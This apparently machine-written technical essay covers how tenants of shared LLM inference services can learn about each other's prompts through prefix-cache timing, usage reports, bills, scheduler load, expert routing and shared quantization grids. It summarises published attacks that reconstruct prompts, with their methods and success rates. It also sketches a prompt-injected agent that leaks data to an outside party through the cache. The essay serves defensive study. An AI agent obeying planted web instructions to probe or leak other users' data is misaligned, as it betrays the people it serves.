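# Bounding information leakage between tenants of shared machine learning inference services

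## Shared inference services and how information can cross between customers

An inference service runs a trained machine learning model for customers who send it requests over a network. With a language model, the customer sends a prompt, such as a question with a document attached, and receives generated text. The customers, or tenants, share machines. Their requests wait in the same queues and run on the same accelerators, and the service keeps intermediate results from one request to speed up later ones. Sharing makes the service much cheaper, but it also allows one tenant's activity to change what another tenant sees. A tenant who measures these changes carefully may learn something about another tenant's data.

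Suppose Alice sends a long contract and asks for a summary. A few minutes later Bob, an unrelated customer, sends the same contract with his own question, and his answer starts sooner than usual for a document of that length. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this kind of effect on a small open model running on one NVIDIA A100 processor. With an opening text of 2,119 tokens (words or pieces of words), the first piece of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds when the text was new and 32.8 milliseconds when an earlier request had used it. Bob never sees Alice's prompt, but if he can tell 33 milliseconds from 150, he knows that somebody recently sent that contract.

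### The path of a request

A request first reaches a gateway, which passes it to one of several instances. Each instance is a copy of the model with its own processors, queue and cache, and the gateway favors one whose cache already holds the start of the prompt. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* goes through the code of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, in detail. When a request arrives, vLLM turns the text into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue. A scheduler then works in steps. Each step is one pass through the model over a batch of work from many requests, up to a fixed limit of tokens.

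The model processes the prompt in a phase called prefill. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two vectors that later tokens use to draw on earlier text. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. The model then produces the rest one token at a time in the decode phase. For each new token, it reads all the keys and values so far, which are stored in the KV cache.

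Providers batch requests from different customers to make decode more efficient. The processor has to read the entire model from memory to produce a single token, so serving one request at a time would waste most of its arithmetic capacity (*GAUSS*, 2026, a paper on simulating such services). Batching lets many requests share that read. Current engines also update the batch after each step, removing finished requests and adding waiting ones. Alice's and Bob's requests may therefore share a batch for some steps and not for others.

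Requests that share a batch can slow each other down. If Alice's long prefill joins a batch in which Bob's answer is already being generated, his next token has to wait for her prefill. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes this stall and two remedies. Operators can split long prompts into chunks, which limits the stall in each step, or run prefill and decode on separate machines, which removes it.

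The delay before the first token of an answer, the time to first token, has three parts in the model that Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, use:

*T* = *g* + *q* + *e*

Here *g* is the time spent in the network and the gateway, *q* the time in the queue, and *e* the duration of the steps that process the prompt. Other customers can affect all three. Their traffic loads the gateway, their requests may be ahead in the queue, and each step takes as long as its whole batch requires, so *e* depends partly on the other requests in the batch. In the example, though, Bob's reply is early because his request skipped most of its own prefill.

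### The prefix cache

The keys and values for a stretch of text depend only on that text and what precedes it. If two prompts start the same way, the engine can therefore compute the keys and values for the shared part once, store them in a prefix cache, and reuse them. A request hits the cache if the keys and values for the start of its prompt are already stored, and misses if the engine has to compute them.

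vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes an engine that cuts a prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and labels each full block with a hash, or short fingerprint, of its tokens and the previous block's label. Each label therefore represents the entire text up to the end of its block. When Bob's prompt arrives, the engine computes its labels, finds the longest run of matches from the beginning, and computes only the rest of the prompt. A contract of 2,119 tokens fills 132 blocks, with seven tokens left over. Those seven share a block with the start of Alice's question, so the engine has to recompute them for Bob, who asks something else. If Alice had typed her name above the contract, all her labels would differ from Bob's, and the engine could not reuse any of her blocks for him.

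The entries are numerical arrays, and Bob cannot read them. He can only submit a text and see whether it hits. A request sent for this purpose is called a probe. Each probe leaves its own entry, so once Bob has probed for the contract, it will hit whether or not Alice ever sent it, and probing again tells him nothing about her until that entry is removed. vLLM discards the least recently used blocks when it needs the memory, while commercial providers describe keeping entries for between five minutes and 24 hours.

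Commercial services also do not cache short prompts. OpenAI sets the minimum at 1,024 tokens for its recent models. This is a weak safeguard against probing. A prober has to match a long stretch of someone's prompt exactly, but software agents put the same long instructions and tool descriptions at the start of every request. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 such openings collected from public coding agents, all longer than 1,024 tokens. A prober can meet the minimum with this public text and put the guess about private text after it.

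### What a tenant can observe

Bob can observe more than timing. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a companion to *Isonomy*, counts everything a tenant receives as observable: the arrival time of each token, the content, the usage report, the bill and any rejection.

On many services, customers can detect a cache hit from the usage report, without timing the response. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide lists separate fields for the number of input tokens read from the cache and the number written to it, and OpenAI returns similar counts. The bill also reveals cache hits. On most recent OpenAI models, a token read from the cache costs a tenth of the ordinary input price, and a token newly written to it costs one and a quarter times that price. Bob's contract therefore costs about a twelfth as much on a hit as on a miss that creates a new entry.

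Rate limits could also leak information in principle. Anthropic does not count cache hits against a customer's limit, so the point at which Bob's requests start to fail could depend on his cache hits. OpenAI counts cached tokens in full, which prevents this leak. Both companies state that caching does not affect how the model generates its answer. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao say a hit may slightly change the numerical details of the output, but their defense does not cover that possibility.

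### Tenants and trust boundaries

Whether Bob gets a faster reply depends on which tenants the service allows to share cached blocks. The large providers now limit reuse to an account or part of one. Engines also let operators set a different boundary through salting, in which the operator mixes an extra value into the label of the first block. Because the labels are chained, every later label changes too. If Alice and Bob have different salts, Bob's request misses the cache and he waits 150 milliseconds.

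However, a single account may cover several parties that don't trust each other. Many people reach a model through a relay, a company that resells access to several providers and forwards its customers' requests under its own credentials. Alice and Bob may have separate accounts at the relay and still look like a single customer to the provider. Careful configuration may not fix this. Sun and colleagues point out that Anthropic caps an organization at 100 workspaces, and a workspace is the smallest unit of cache isolation. A relay with more than 100 customers therefore has to let some of them share a cache, unless it adds its own separator to their requests.

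The same problem can arise inside one company. An API key, the credential that a program presents to the service, lets its holder send requests and charge them to an account. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao argue that the key should not also let its holder learn about other requests made with it. This hardly mattered when one person wrote every request and read every answer, but agents send requests that nobody reviews, and text from a web page can instruct an agent to probe for information about other requests. The argument seems right to me in principle, but it would require much finer isolation than providers sell today.

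### The confinement problem

The worry that a service will leak its customers' data is older than machine learning services. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote. An operating system can stop the program from accessing files it has no right to, but the customer also needs to be sure that it does not pass the data on to the program's owner.

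Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data to its owner. The program could keep the data until its owner called it, write them to a file, or send a message. It could also encode them in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the bill's format would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take more drastic measures. The program could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time could read the message from the system's speed. Lampson grouped these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are not intended for communication.

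Much of Lampson's list applies to Bob. His discount corresponds to Lampson's bill, and his early reply corresponds to the system load. The prefix cache is harder to classify. It resembles storage because Alice's request writes it and Bob's reads it, but Bob can read it only through speed, price and counts.

Two of Lampson's remarks bear directly on bounding leakage. First, noise does not close a channel. If the program has any effect on the system, however faint, a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though it may take very long. Second, to block a covert channel completely, the customer must specify in advance what the program may put into it, and the system must enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down. Lampson expected this to be demanding, and suggested bounding the channel's capacity as a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage.

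### Covert channels and side channels

Lampson's program leaks information deliberately, while Alice does so unintentionally, and the two cases have separate names. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) uses "covert channel" in the narrow sense, where a sender and a receiver work together. In a side channel, a victim gives information away through its ordinary activity.

The same prefix cache can serve as a covert channel or a side channel. Suppose hidden instructions have taken over an agent in Alice's account, and the agent and Bob have the same numbered list of long random texts. The agent goes down the list, submitting a text to send a 1 or skipping it to send a 0. Bob then probes each text in turn and reads a fast reply as a 1, using the cache as a covert channel. The cache is a side channel if Alice merely uploads her contract and Bob uses the same probe to test guesses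 about which contract it was.

Ge and colleagues treat a covert channel as the worst case for bandwidth because a cooperating sender can choose whatever signal is easiest to read. A limit on what two cooperating parties can send through a resource therefore also limits what an unwitting victim reveals through it, provided the limit covers everything the victim might do. A limit on the victim's leakage, however, does not limit what cooperating parties can send. Ge and colleagues give the example of the wires that link a computer's processors and memory. Two programs can signal to each other by varying how much of the wires' bandwidth they use, but when Ge and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated a side channel that used bandwidth alone.

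They also considered covert channels impossible to prevent in a public cloud, where a rogue program can usually reach the outside world by easier routes. Much the same is true of an agent with internet access. For most tenants, the practical danger is therefore the side channel, and analyzing covert channels is useful mainly for setting an upper bound on how much a side channel can leak.

### Noninterference

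To say that nothing leaks, one needs a definition that does not depend on a list of known channels. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied it under the name noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states it for a deterministic machine. Take the full sequence α of actions by everyone, and let purge(α, Bob) be the same sequence with Alice's actions deleted. The machine is secure if, for every action *a* that Bob might take next,

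test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α, Bob), *a*)

where test is the output Bob receives. If the two sides ever differ, Alice's actions have interfered with what Bob sees.

The requirement needs two adjustments for a real service. Timing is partly random, so Bob's observations must have the same distribution in both cases rather than match exactly. Deleting Alice's actions also makes the requirement strict, because Bob must then be unable to tell whether she used the service at all. On a busy machine, her requests could reveal that by lengthening the queue, even if no cache is involved.

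Alice mostly wants to hide the content, so in *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao compare two worlds. In the hit world she sends the contract, and in the miss world she sends, at the same moment, an equally long text that nobody else has. Everything else stays the same. The service satisfies noninterference for her secret if everything Bob can observe from then on has the same distribution in both worlds.

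"Everything" has to include Bob's later requests and those from any second account he opens. Holding back a reply that is ready early would not be enough if the time saved on it then shortened the wait for the requests behind it. The definition does not require the service to hide the length of Alice's prompts or when she sends them. It also excludes cases where she reacts to what an answer says, for example by writing a longer follow-up, because her own behavior would then leak the secret however well the service isolated its tenants.

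### Upper and lower bounds

Few shared services meet that standard exactly, so it is useful to measure how far apart the two worlds are. One measure is Bob's advantage, which is the probability that he answers "cached" when the contract is in the cache minus the probability that he answers "cached" when it is not. His advantage is 0 if he is purely guessing and 1 if he is always right.

Suppose Bob answers "cached" whenever the first token arrives within 90 milliseconds, and this happens in 96% of trials in the hit world and 4% in the miss world (invented figures). His advantage is then 0.92. Up to sampling error, this is a lower bound on the leak, because the best method does at least as well as Bob's.

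An upper bound on leakage applies even to attack methods nobody has tried. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao call a service secure at level ε if the distance between the two worlds is at most ε for every pattern of traffic, every victim who meets their conditions, and every set of attacking accounts within a stated rate limit. No rule Bob devises can then have an advantage above ε. Such a bound can be true and still give him little information, because an advantage never exceeds 1 anyway and the real leak may be far below the proven figure.

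People most often misinterpret low measurements. If Bob's 90-millisecond rule had scored 0.03, the service might have been well isolated, or he might have overlooked the usage report. Sun and colleagues list other reasons a probe might find nothing: the entry never formed, it expired, or the probe went to a different machine.

The term "upper bound" adds to the confusion because statisticians use it too. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao tested whether short requests on three commercial services could detect that another request carried a very long prompt. For requests sent just after the long one, the 95% upper bounds on the detection advantage were between 0.019 and 0.037. These bounds account for chance variation in the measurements, but they cover only the routes and timing statistics used in the test, so a more sophisticated attack could achieve a larger advantage.

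Bounding the leakage from every possible attack requires a proof, and a proof requires a model of the machine. In 2018 Ge and colleagues cited proven upper bounds for the cache side channels of some cryptographic programs, but they considered it beyond the formal methods of the time to prove that a complex system had no timing channels. The theorems in *Where the Savings Go* avoid part of that difficulty by assuming that the duration of a step depends on the number and length of the requests in it, plus noise unrelated to what the cache holds. Many current models break this assumption because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to different parts of the network according to its content. Sun and Xiao say that their theorems do not cover such models, although their attack worked on one.

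## How caches, schedulers and batches reveal one customer's activity

### From matching blocks to an earlier reply

Bob's reply arrives earlier when more blocks at the start of his prompt are already in the cache. vLLM reuses only whole blocks, so a prober who correctly guesses only the first 15 tokens of a 16-token block sees the same result as one who guesses none.

SGLang, another popular open-source engine, keeps prefixes in a tree and matches them token by token. Addagada notes that a probe can reveal the exact length of the match, so an attacker can learn how much of a partly correct guess is right.

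The saved time grows roughly in proportion to the number of matching blocks. In Addagada's measurement with the 2,119-token text, a hit saved 116.8 milliseconds over 132 blocks, or just under 0.9 milliseconds per block. Because a supposedly new text may still be in the cache from an earlier trial, Addagada checked on the server that the hit rate stayed below 5% in the trials with new text. The gap also appeared with a different engine, llama.cpp, on an Apple processor. There, a reply to cached text took about 9% as long as a reply to new text, compared with 22% on the A100, so the effect seems to come from prefix caching in general rather than from vLLM specifically.

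Through this channel, Bob can estimate how many blocks from the beginning of a recently sent text are still in the cache. He cannot see who sent the text or how often. The estimate can also mislead him, because vLLM discards the end of a finished request before its beginning when memory runs short. A smaller saving than Bob expected could mean that the cached text differs from his after some point, or that vLLM has already discarded the end of the cached text.

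Sending several probes at once does not give an attacker several independent readings. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao sent eight probes for the same uncached text from new accounts within about 5 to 14 milliseconds. In at least 99.6% of trials, the number of probes that had to compute the text equaled the number of instances they reached. The other probes hit cache entries that the first ones had just created.

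### The first reconstruction attacks

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use this timing gap to reconstruct a prompt, not just check whether a known text is in the cache. If an engine caches every token separately, the attacker can test a guess for one token and then build on it. The paper's classifier told hits from misses for single tokens with 99% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.3%. Using it, the attack recovered system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer puts in front of every user's message, with an average accuracy of 89%. Each recovered token took about 111 requests.

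Song and colleagues also examined semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. A fast reply reveals that somebody has already asked a similar question, even if they worded it differently. The researchers distinguished cache hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy using one trial and 95.4% using five.

They informed the large providers and SGLang's developers in September 2024. SGLang's team replied that another group had reported the issue the same week.

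In February 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented a second attack, PromptPeek, in the security conference paper *I Know What You Asked*. It used the order of replies instead of their delay. Under its longest prefix match policy, SGLang first serves the waiting requests with the most text already cached. An attacker who submits several candidates can therefore learn from the serving order which one matches another user's prompt. In simulated workloads with a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100, the attack recovered all or part of a user's input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the surrounding template. It succeeded in 98% of cases when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and in 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height.

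Addagada points out that success rates are comparable only if the attackers have the same goal and prior knowledge, which is rarely so across papers. These percentages therefore do not rank the two attacks. Still, the reports had an effect. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists the timing gap in vLLM as a potential vulnerability.

The engines have also changed since. vLLM 0.26 no longer allows single-token blocks, so an attacker who wants to reconstruct free text has to guess 16 tokens at once, which means about 10<sup>83</sup> possibilities with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. SGLang 0.5.16 serves requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal that PromptPeek used. But neither change protects Alice's contract, because Bob already has the text and can check whether it is in the cache with a single request, whatever the block size.

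### Where the saved time goes

All of this work looked for the signal in the reply to the probe, or in its place among the attacker's other requests. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao instead asked what happens to the processor time that a cache hit saves, and they found four places where it can show up.

A request that hits the cache finishes sooner, and its bill or usage report may show a discount. Requests waiting behind it also start and finish sooner. A hit needs fewer new cache blocks, so the engine discards less old data, and a customer may later notice that their own entries survived. Any records that a defense keeps about hits can also become visible in this way. If the processor sits idle during the time saved, it may run faster afterwards. In a small benchmark, Sun and Xiao found that the five steps after such a pause ran about 45 milliseconds faster.

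They do not claim that the list is complete. Their main result is about the requests waiting behind the cache hit, because each one's wait is shortened by the full time the hit saves.

To see why, suppose that requests wait in one queue and the engine serves them in order of arrival. Bob's probe takes *p* milliseconds if it hits and *p* + *s* if it misses, and the requests behind it take *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The *n*th request behind the probe then finishes after

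*p* + *c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*n*</sub> if the probe hits, and

*p* + *s* + *c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*n*</sub> if it misses.

The difference is *s* for every *n*. Similarly, if the first customer in a supermarket line takes five minutes less to check out, everyone in the line gets home a full five minutes earlier.

The argument holds only if the scheduler never idles while work is waiting. It then starts each step as soon as the last one ends, so the lead carries over. The lead disappears only when the queue empties. A request that arrives after that finishes at the same time in both cases, apart from the effect on the hardware. In October 2026, Sun and Xiao read the code or documentation of nine widely used engines. All nine work in steps and, by default, admit waiting requests in order of arrival.

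They then measured the effect on an idle vLLM engine running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one L40S processor. They placed 16 short requests of 256 tokens each, which they call listeners, behind a probe. The listeners had nothing in common with the text under test. When 1,024 tokens of the probe were cached, each listener finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, reducing their combined waiting time by more than a second.

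Bob can still learn whether somebody recently sent a certain text, but now from the timing of requests that don't contain that text, which he can send from a different account. Delaying only the reply to the probe therefore does not hide the cache hit.

#### How a small hit becomes a large delay

On an idle engine, the scheduler's steps can magnify the time saved by a 16-token cache hit. The hit should otherwise be almost impossible to notice, since it saves only about a millisecond of computation.

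In this setup, vLLM processes at most 2,048 prompt tokens per step. Sun and Xiao chose the prompt lengths so that, after a cache hit, the rest of the probe and the first listener exactly fill one step, and each later listener fills a step of its own. After a miss, vLLM must process 16 more of the probe's tokens, so the last 16 tokens of the first listener move to the next step. There they displace 16 tokens of the second listener, and so on down the queue. A listener gets its first output token only after vLLM has processed its entire prompt, so the 16-token shift delays that output by a whole step.

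The first seven of eight listeners finished 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier after a hit. For the last one the difference was only about 30 milliseconds, because its extra step contained nothing but the 16 leftover tokens. (Even a nearly empty step takes that long, presumably because the processor still has to read the whole model from memory.)

Bob would have learned very little from the reply to the probe itself. The best rule Sun and Xiao tried on its time to first token had an advantage of 0.07, compared with 0.987 from the listeners. With another model, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.16 and 0.980. In a related test with only four requests, the reply to the probe arrived 1.4 to 4.4 milliseconds later after a hit, for hits of up to 1,024 tokens, so anyone who assumed that hits are always faster would have misread those replies. The probe's step was full with or without a hit, and Sun and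 Xiao did not find out why it took longer after one.

The copying also occurs on SGLang, where hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens shifted the listeners' timings by 9 to 389 milliseconds, with advantages of 0.957 to 0.983. On vLLM, it affects answers already in progress as well as requests still in the queue. With 16 answers running when the probe arrived, a hit in the same range of lengths made their next six tokens arrive 8 to 279 milliseconds earlier.

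Sun and Xiao mention earlier attacks on shared queues, which timed packets in a network or tasks in a web browser. Those attacks worked only while the victim was active, because the victim's own work caused the delay. With a cache, Bob can still detect the effect of Alice's text as long as it stays cached, even if she logged off long before he sends his probe.

These advantages come from an engine with no other customers, which is the best case for the attacker. Sun and Xiao also ran a version of the attack under realistic traffic, and it stayed accurate up to moderate load.

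### Load on the scheduler

The remaining channels do not require a hit, and some of them would exist on a service with no prefix cache at all.

The simplest signal is load. A customer whose requests share a queue or a batch with Alice's may notice that she is using the service, and roughly how much. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this on vLLM with an L40S GPU and Qwen3-8B. When long-running requests made up half to three quarters of the traffic, ordinary users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%. The time between output tokens rose by about 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7%.

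The second effect comes from memory, since each decode step reads the stored keys and values of every running answer. Wang and colleagues model the duration of a step as

*T* ≈ *a* · *F* / *W* + *b*

where *F* is the number of tokens whose keys and values the running requests hold, *a* the memory that one token takes up, *W* the speed at which the processor reads memory, and *b* the time for everything else. For Qwen3-8B at the usual 16-bit precision, *a* is about 147 kilobytes, and an L40S reads about 864 gigabytes per second. Every 10,000 tokens of other people's conversations should therefore add about 1.7 milliseconds to the wait for each of Bob's tokens. Profiling supported the model. The part of the computation that reads the keys and values slowed down as their total grew, while the parts that do not read them kept a constant speed. A small classifier could follow the memory in use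 from the intervals between a customer's own tokens.

Here, the pace of Bob's answer depends on the combined length of all active conversations, not on their content. Bob therefore cannot tell one long conversation from ten short ones. He learns something about Alice in particular only if he has another reason to think that she accounts for most of the load.

Wang and colleagues also show that if memory is free and the engine is not saturated, one long request delays the first token of another, on average, by at most the long request's prefill time divided by the number of places in the batch. This limit seems to divide the delay among requests, but it is consistent with the copied saving because it averages over ordinary requests, most of which do not arrive right behind the long one. Bob can send his listeners right behind it, so that each of them bears the full delay.

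#### Whether load is visible on commercial services

The copied saving is itself an effect of load, since the listeners notice only that the engine had less to do. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao use this to obtain a limit. Let Λ<sub>h</sub> be the best advantage with which a set of other requests can tell whether Bob sent his probe at all, in the case where it hits, and Λ<sub>m</sub> the same for a miss. Their advantage in telling a hit from a miss is then at most

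Λ<sub>h</sub> + Λ<sub>m</sub>

because the two cases can differ from each other by no more than the sum of their distances from a third, in which he sent nothing. If nobody can detect the load of a request, nobody can detect its hit through other requests either.

Sun and Xiao tested whether short requests on commercial services could detect a very long one, without accessing anyone's data. In their largest run, on Anthropic's service, a prompt of 131,072 tokens took 1.4 seconds longer to return its first token than a 64-token prompt. The typical delay of short requests sent just after it rose by 2.2 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 5.5, so the long prompt may have had no effect on them. The main runs on the OpenAI and Gemini services gave similar results.

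A likely reason is that a large service spreads requests over many machines. The sender does not control where they go, and in the earlier runs on Anthropic the replies to a burst came back in nearly random order, scattered by 100 to 190 milliseconds. An attack that needs its requests to stay in order behind the probe is unlikely to work under those conditions. The laboratory result shows what the common engines do when requests share a queue, but it does not necessarily describe how these three services behave. The test used the time to first token, however, so it is weaker evidence about the intervals between later tokens, which Wang and colleagues measured.

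#### A slower reply without a hit

Another customer's cache entry can also delay a request that gets no cache hit. Sun and Xiao report this in *Where the Savings Go* for Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model that combines ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation. The two kinds of layer store different data, so the cache may hold a text's data for the ordinary layers but not for the linear ones. If Bob's prompt begins with a text that Alice has sent, vLLM stops his prefill where the shared part ends to save the missing data, and his reply takes 11 to 25 milliseconds longer. The times measured with and without the shared beginning did not overlap. The input is again the start of Alice's text, but here a match slows the reply instead of speeding it up.

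### Routing that depends on the batch

In the channels so far, Bob observes time. When requests share a batch, the content of his answer can also depend on other customers.

The clearest historical example involves mixture-of-experts models, in which a router decides which parts of a layer, the experts, process each token. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, looked at a scheme called expert choice. Each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch and accepts only the top *K*, where

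*K* = (tokens in the batch × γ) / (number of experts)

and γ is the average number of experts per token. With 200 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert takes 25 tokens. A token that no expert accepts passes through the layer unprocessed. Alice's and Bob's tokens therefore compete for the same places, and his output can change because one of hers ranked higher.

This would normally tell Bob little beyond the fact that the competition was strong. Yona and colleagues extracted much more by using ties. If Bob correctly guesses Alice's text up to and including some token, his token and hers receive the same score. When the two compete for the last place, the expert accepts whichever comes first in the batch, so changing the order changes Bob's output. If his guess is wrong, the order makes no difference. Bob can thus identify Alice's exact token from changes in the numbers the model uses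 to choose his next word.

One attack on a modified version of Mixtral, an open model, completely recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words, but under very favorable conditions. The researchers used only the model's first two layers, replaced its router with expert-choice routing, and rounded the router's weights to produce ties. The secrets were common English words, spelled out in single letters. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could put the same secret in it repeatedly. An ordinary customer of a commercial service that runs a closed model has none of these three advantages. The attack mainly shows that a rule for sharing capacity can leak content even if its designers thought only about efficiency.

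Models that route each token independently do not have this competition, but their timing may still depend on content. One defense in *Isonomy* processes a dummy token for each token that a cache hit skips. On a mixture-of-experts model under light load, a prober could still detect hits with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. The advantage fell to 0.034 or less when the dummies were the skipped tokens themselves. Since a step takes equally long for every request in it, the wording of one request could in principle slow down its neighbors. How much a neighbor could learn from that is unclear, because the experiment covered only the probe's own reply.

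### Numbers that vary with the batch

Even in a model without experts, the result of a request can depend on the other requests in its batch. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. Programs on an accelerator divide long sums into parts, and may divide them differently for a large batch than for a small one.

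Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changes in batch size as the main reason a service may answer the same prompt differently even when set to always pick the likeliest word. The load on the server determines the batch size, which affects how the calculations are rounded. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes an SGLang mode that removes the variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

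If Alice's presence changes the size of the batch, it can slightly change the probabilities of Bob's next word, and occasionally the word itself. Strict noninterference forbids this. Thinking Machines does not regard the variation as a leak between users, and in the everyday sense this is right, because the size of the batch is the only thing about other users' requests that affects Bob's output.

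A more serious problem arises if the values in Alice's request affect the rounding of Bob's. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, found this in dynamic quantization, a technique that converts a model's intermediate values to 8-bit numbers while it runs. In the integer version, the engine finds the largest and smallest values and divides the range between them into 255 equal intervals of width

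α = (max − min) / 255

The server then rounds each value to the nearest point on this grid. Some configurations use one grid for the entire batch. Suppose Bob's values lie between −1 and 1 (invented figures). If his request runs alone, the grid spacing is about 0.008, and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.502. If Alice's request is in the same batch and her values range from −10 to 10, the spacing rises to 0.078 and the same value becomes 0.471. The range of Alice's values therefore changes the probabilities for Bob's next word.

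Even one range per layer can reveal Alice's tokens, because the range depends on them, its effect accumulates over many layers, and an attacker with a copy of the model can compute how each possible token would have changed his own output. Foerster and colleagues recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in their language-model experiments. They needed only the log probability of the top token in the attacker's own answer, which some services provide.

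The experiments used batches of two, with one request from the attacker and one from the victim. Foerster and colleagues argue that an attacker could reproduce these conditions in a larger batch by filling every other place with copies of one request, though this would be difficult when the service is busy. They also expect differences in hardware and software to make exact comparison difficult in practice.

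Whether a service is exposed depends on whether it is set to use a shared grid. Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM uses one by default when it converts a model to the 8-bit floating-point format during loading, as do the dynamic quantization tools of the general-purpose frameworks PyTorch and ONNX Runtime. SGLang offers it as an option. Giving each token its own grid removes the channel. Most language-model engines already do this in their 8-bit integer modes because it is more accurate and can be faster, so an operator who serves several customers has little reason to keep the shared grid.

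## Channel capacity: the most two cooperating customers could send

The channels described so far work in different ways, but information theory measures all of them in bits. Suppose again that the hijacked agent in Alice's account signals to Bob through the prefix cache, submitting a text to send a 1 and skipping it to send a 0. The channel's capacity is the highest rate at which the two can communicate reliably. It also limits, on average, how much an unwitting victim reveals through the same channel.

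### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The theory comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a message before anyone has received it. If the message *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible messages. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 equally likely texts has 10. Entropy is lower when some messages are likelier than others. In one of Shannon's examples, a source produces four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives 1.75 bits per letter instead of 2. A code that writes the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111 needs exactly 1.75 digits per letter on average.

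Noise leaves Bob with some uncertainty even after he has made his observation *Y*. The average that remains is the conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*). Mutual information is the amount by which the observation has reduced his uncertainty:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

Suppose half (an invented figure) of the cache entries disappear before Bob can probe for them. His probe always misses if the agent skipped the text to send a 0, and hits half the time if the agent submitted it to send a 1. If the agent sends 0s and 1s equally often, a quarter of Bob's probes hit, and he knows that those are 1s. The rest miss, and a third of the misses are 1s whose entries have disappeared. His remaining uncertainty is zero after a hit and 0.918 bits after a miss, or 0.689 bits on average, so each probe gives him an average of 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

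The agent cannot change the noise, but it can change how often it sends each symbol. Capacity is the mutual information for the best choice of these frequencies:

*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*), taken over all input distributions *p*(*x*)

Here the sender does best by sending a 1 only 40% of the time, since 1s are the unreliable symbol. This raises the figure slightly, to 0.322 bits per probe.

A Z-channel has two symbols, only one of which is subject to noise. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes one in a database that accepts an update only if every user agrees. A user's vote to abort always blocks the update, but a vote to commit has no effect if another user votes to abort.

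Shannon's main theorem explains why capacity is the right limit. At any rate below *C*, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes. The rate need not fall toward zero as errors become rarer, as it would if the sender relied on repetition. At any rate above *C*, no code can do this, and the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least the amount by which the rate exceeds *C*. The proof shows only that good codes exist, and approaching the limit generally requires coding long stretches of a message together.

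Capacity is therefore an upper bound for every code, but only for the channel as modeled. The capacity of 0.322 bits applies if Bob sees only a hit or a miss. If he could also tell a discarded entry from one that never existed, he would receive more. Capacity is also a poor guide to the chance of guessing Alice's data correctly in a single try, so other measures of leakage are needed for unwilling victims.

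### Errors in both directions

When Bob has to judge from timing, he may mistake a miss for a hit as well as the reverse. The simplest model of this is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit arrives wrong with probability *p*, whatever its value and whatever happens to the other bits. Its capacity is easiest to derive from an equivalent form of mutual information:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

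For somebody who knows which bit the agent sent, the only uncertainty about Bob's reading is whether an error occurred. *H*(*Y*|*X*) is therefore the entropy of an event with probability *p*,

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

and the agent cannot change it by choosing different inputs. *H*(*Y*) is at most 1 bit, because Bob's reading has two possible values, and it reaches 1 bit when the agent sends 0s and 1s equally often. The capacity per bit sent is therefore

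*C* = 1 − *h*(*p*)

Shannon considers a channel that sends 1,000 bits per second with 1% errors. Its capacity is 919 bits per second, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong and would need another 81 bits per second of information to find them. Subtracting only the ten wrong bits would give 990, which is too high. With 50% errors the capacity is zero, although half the bits are still right by chance.

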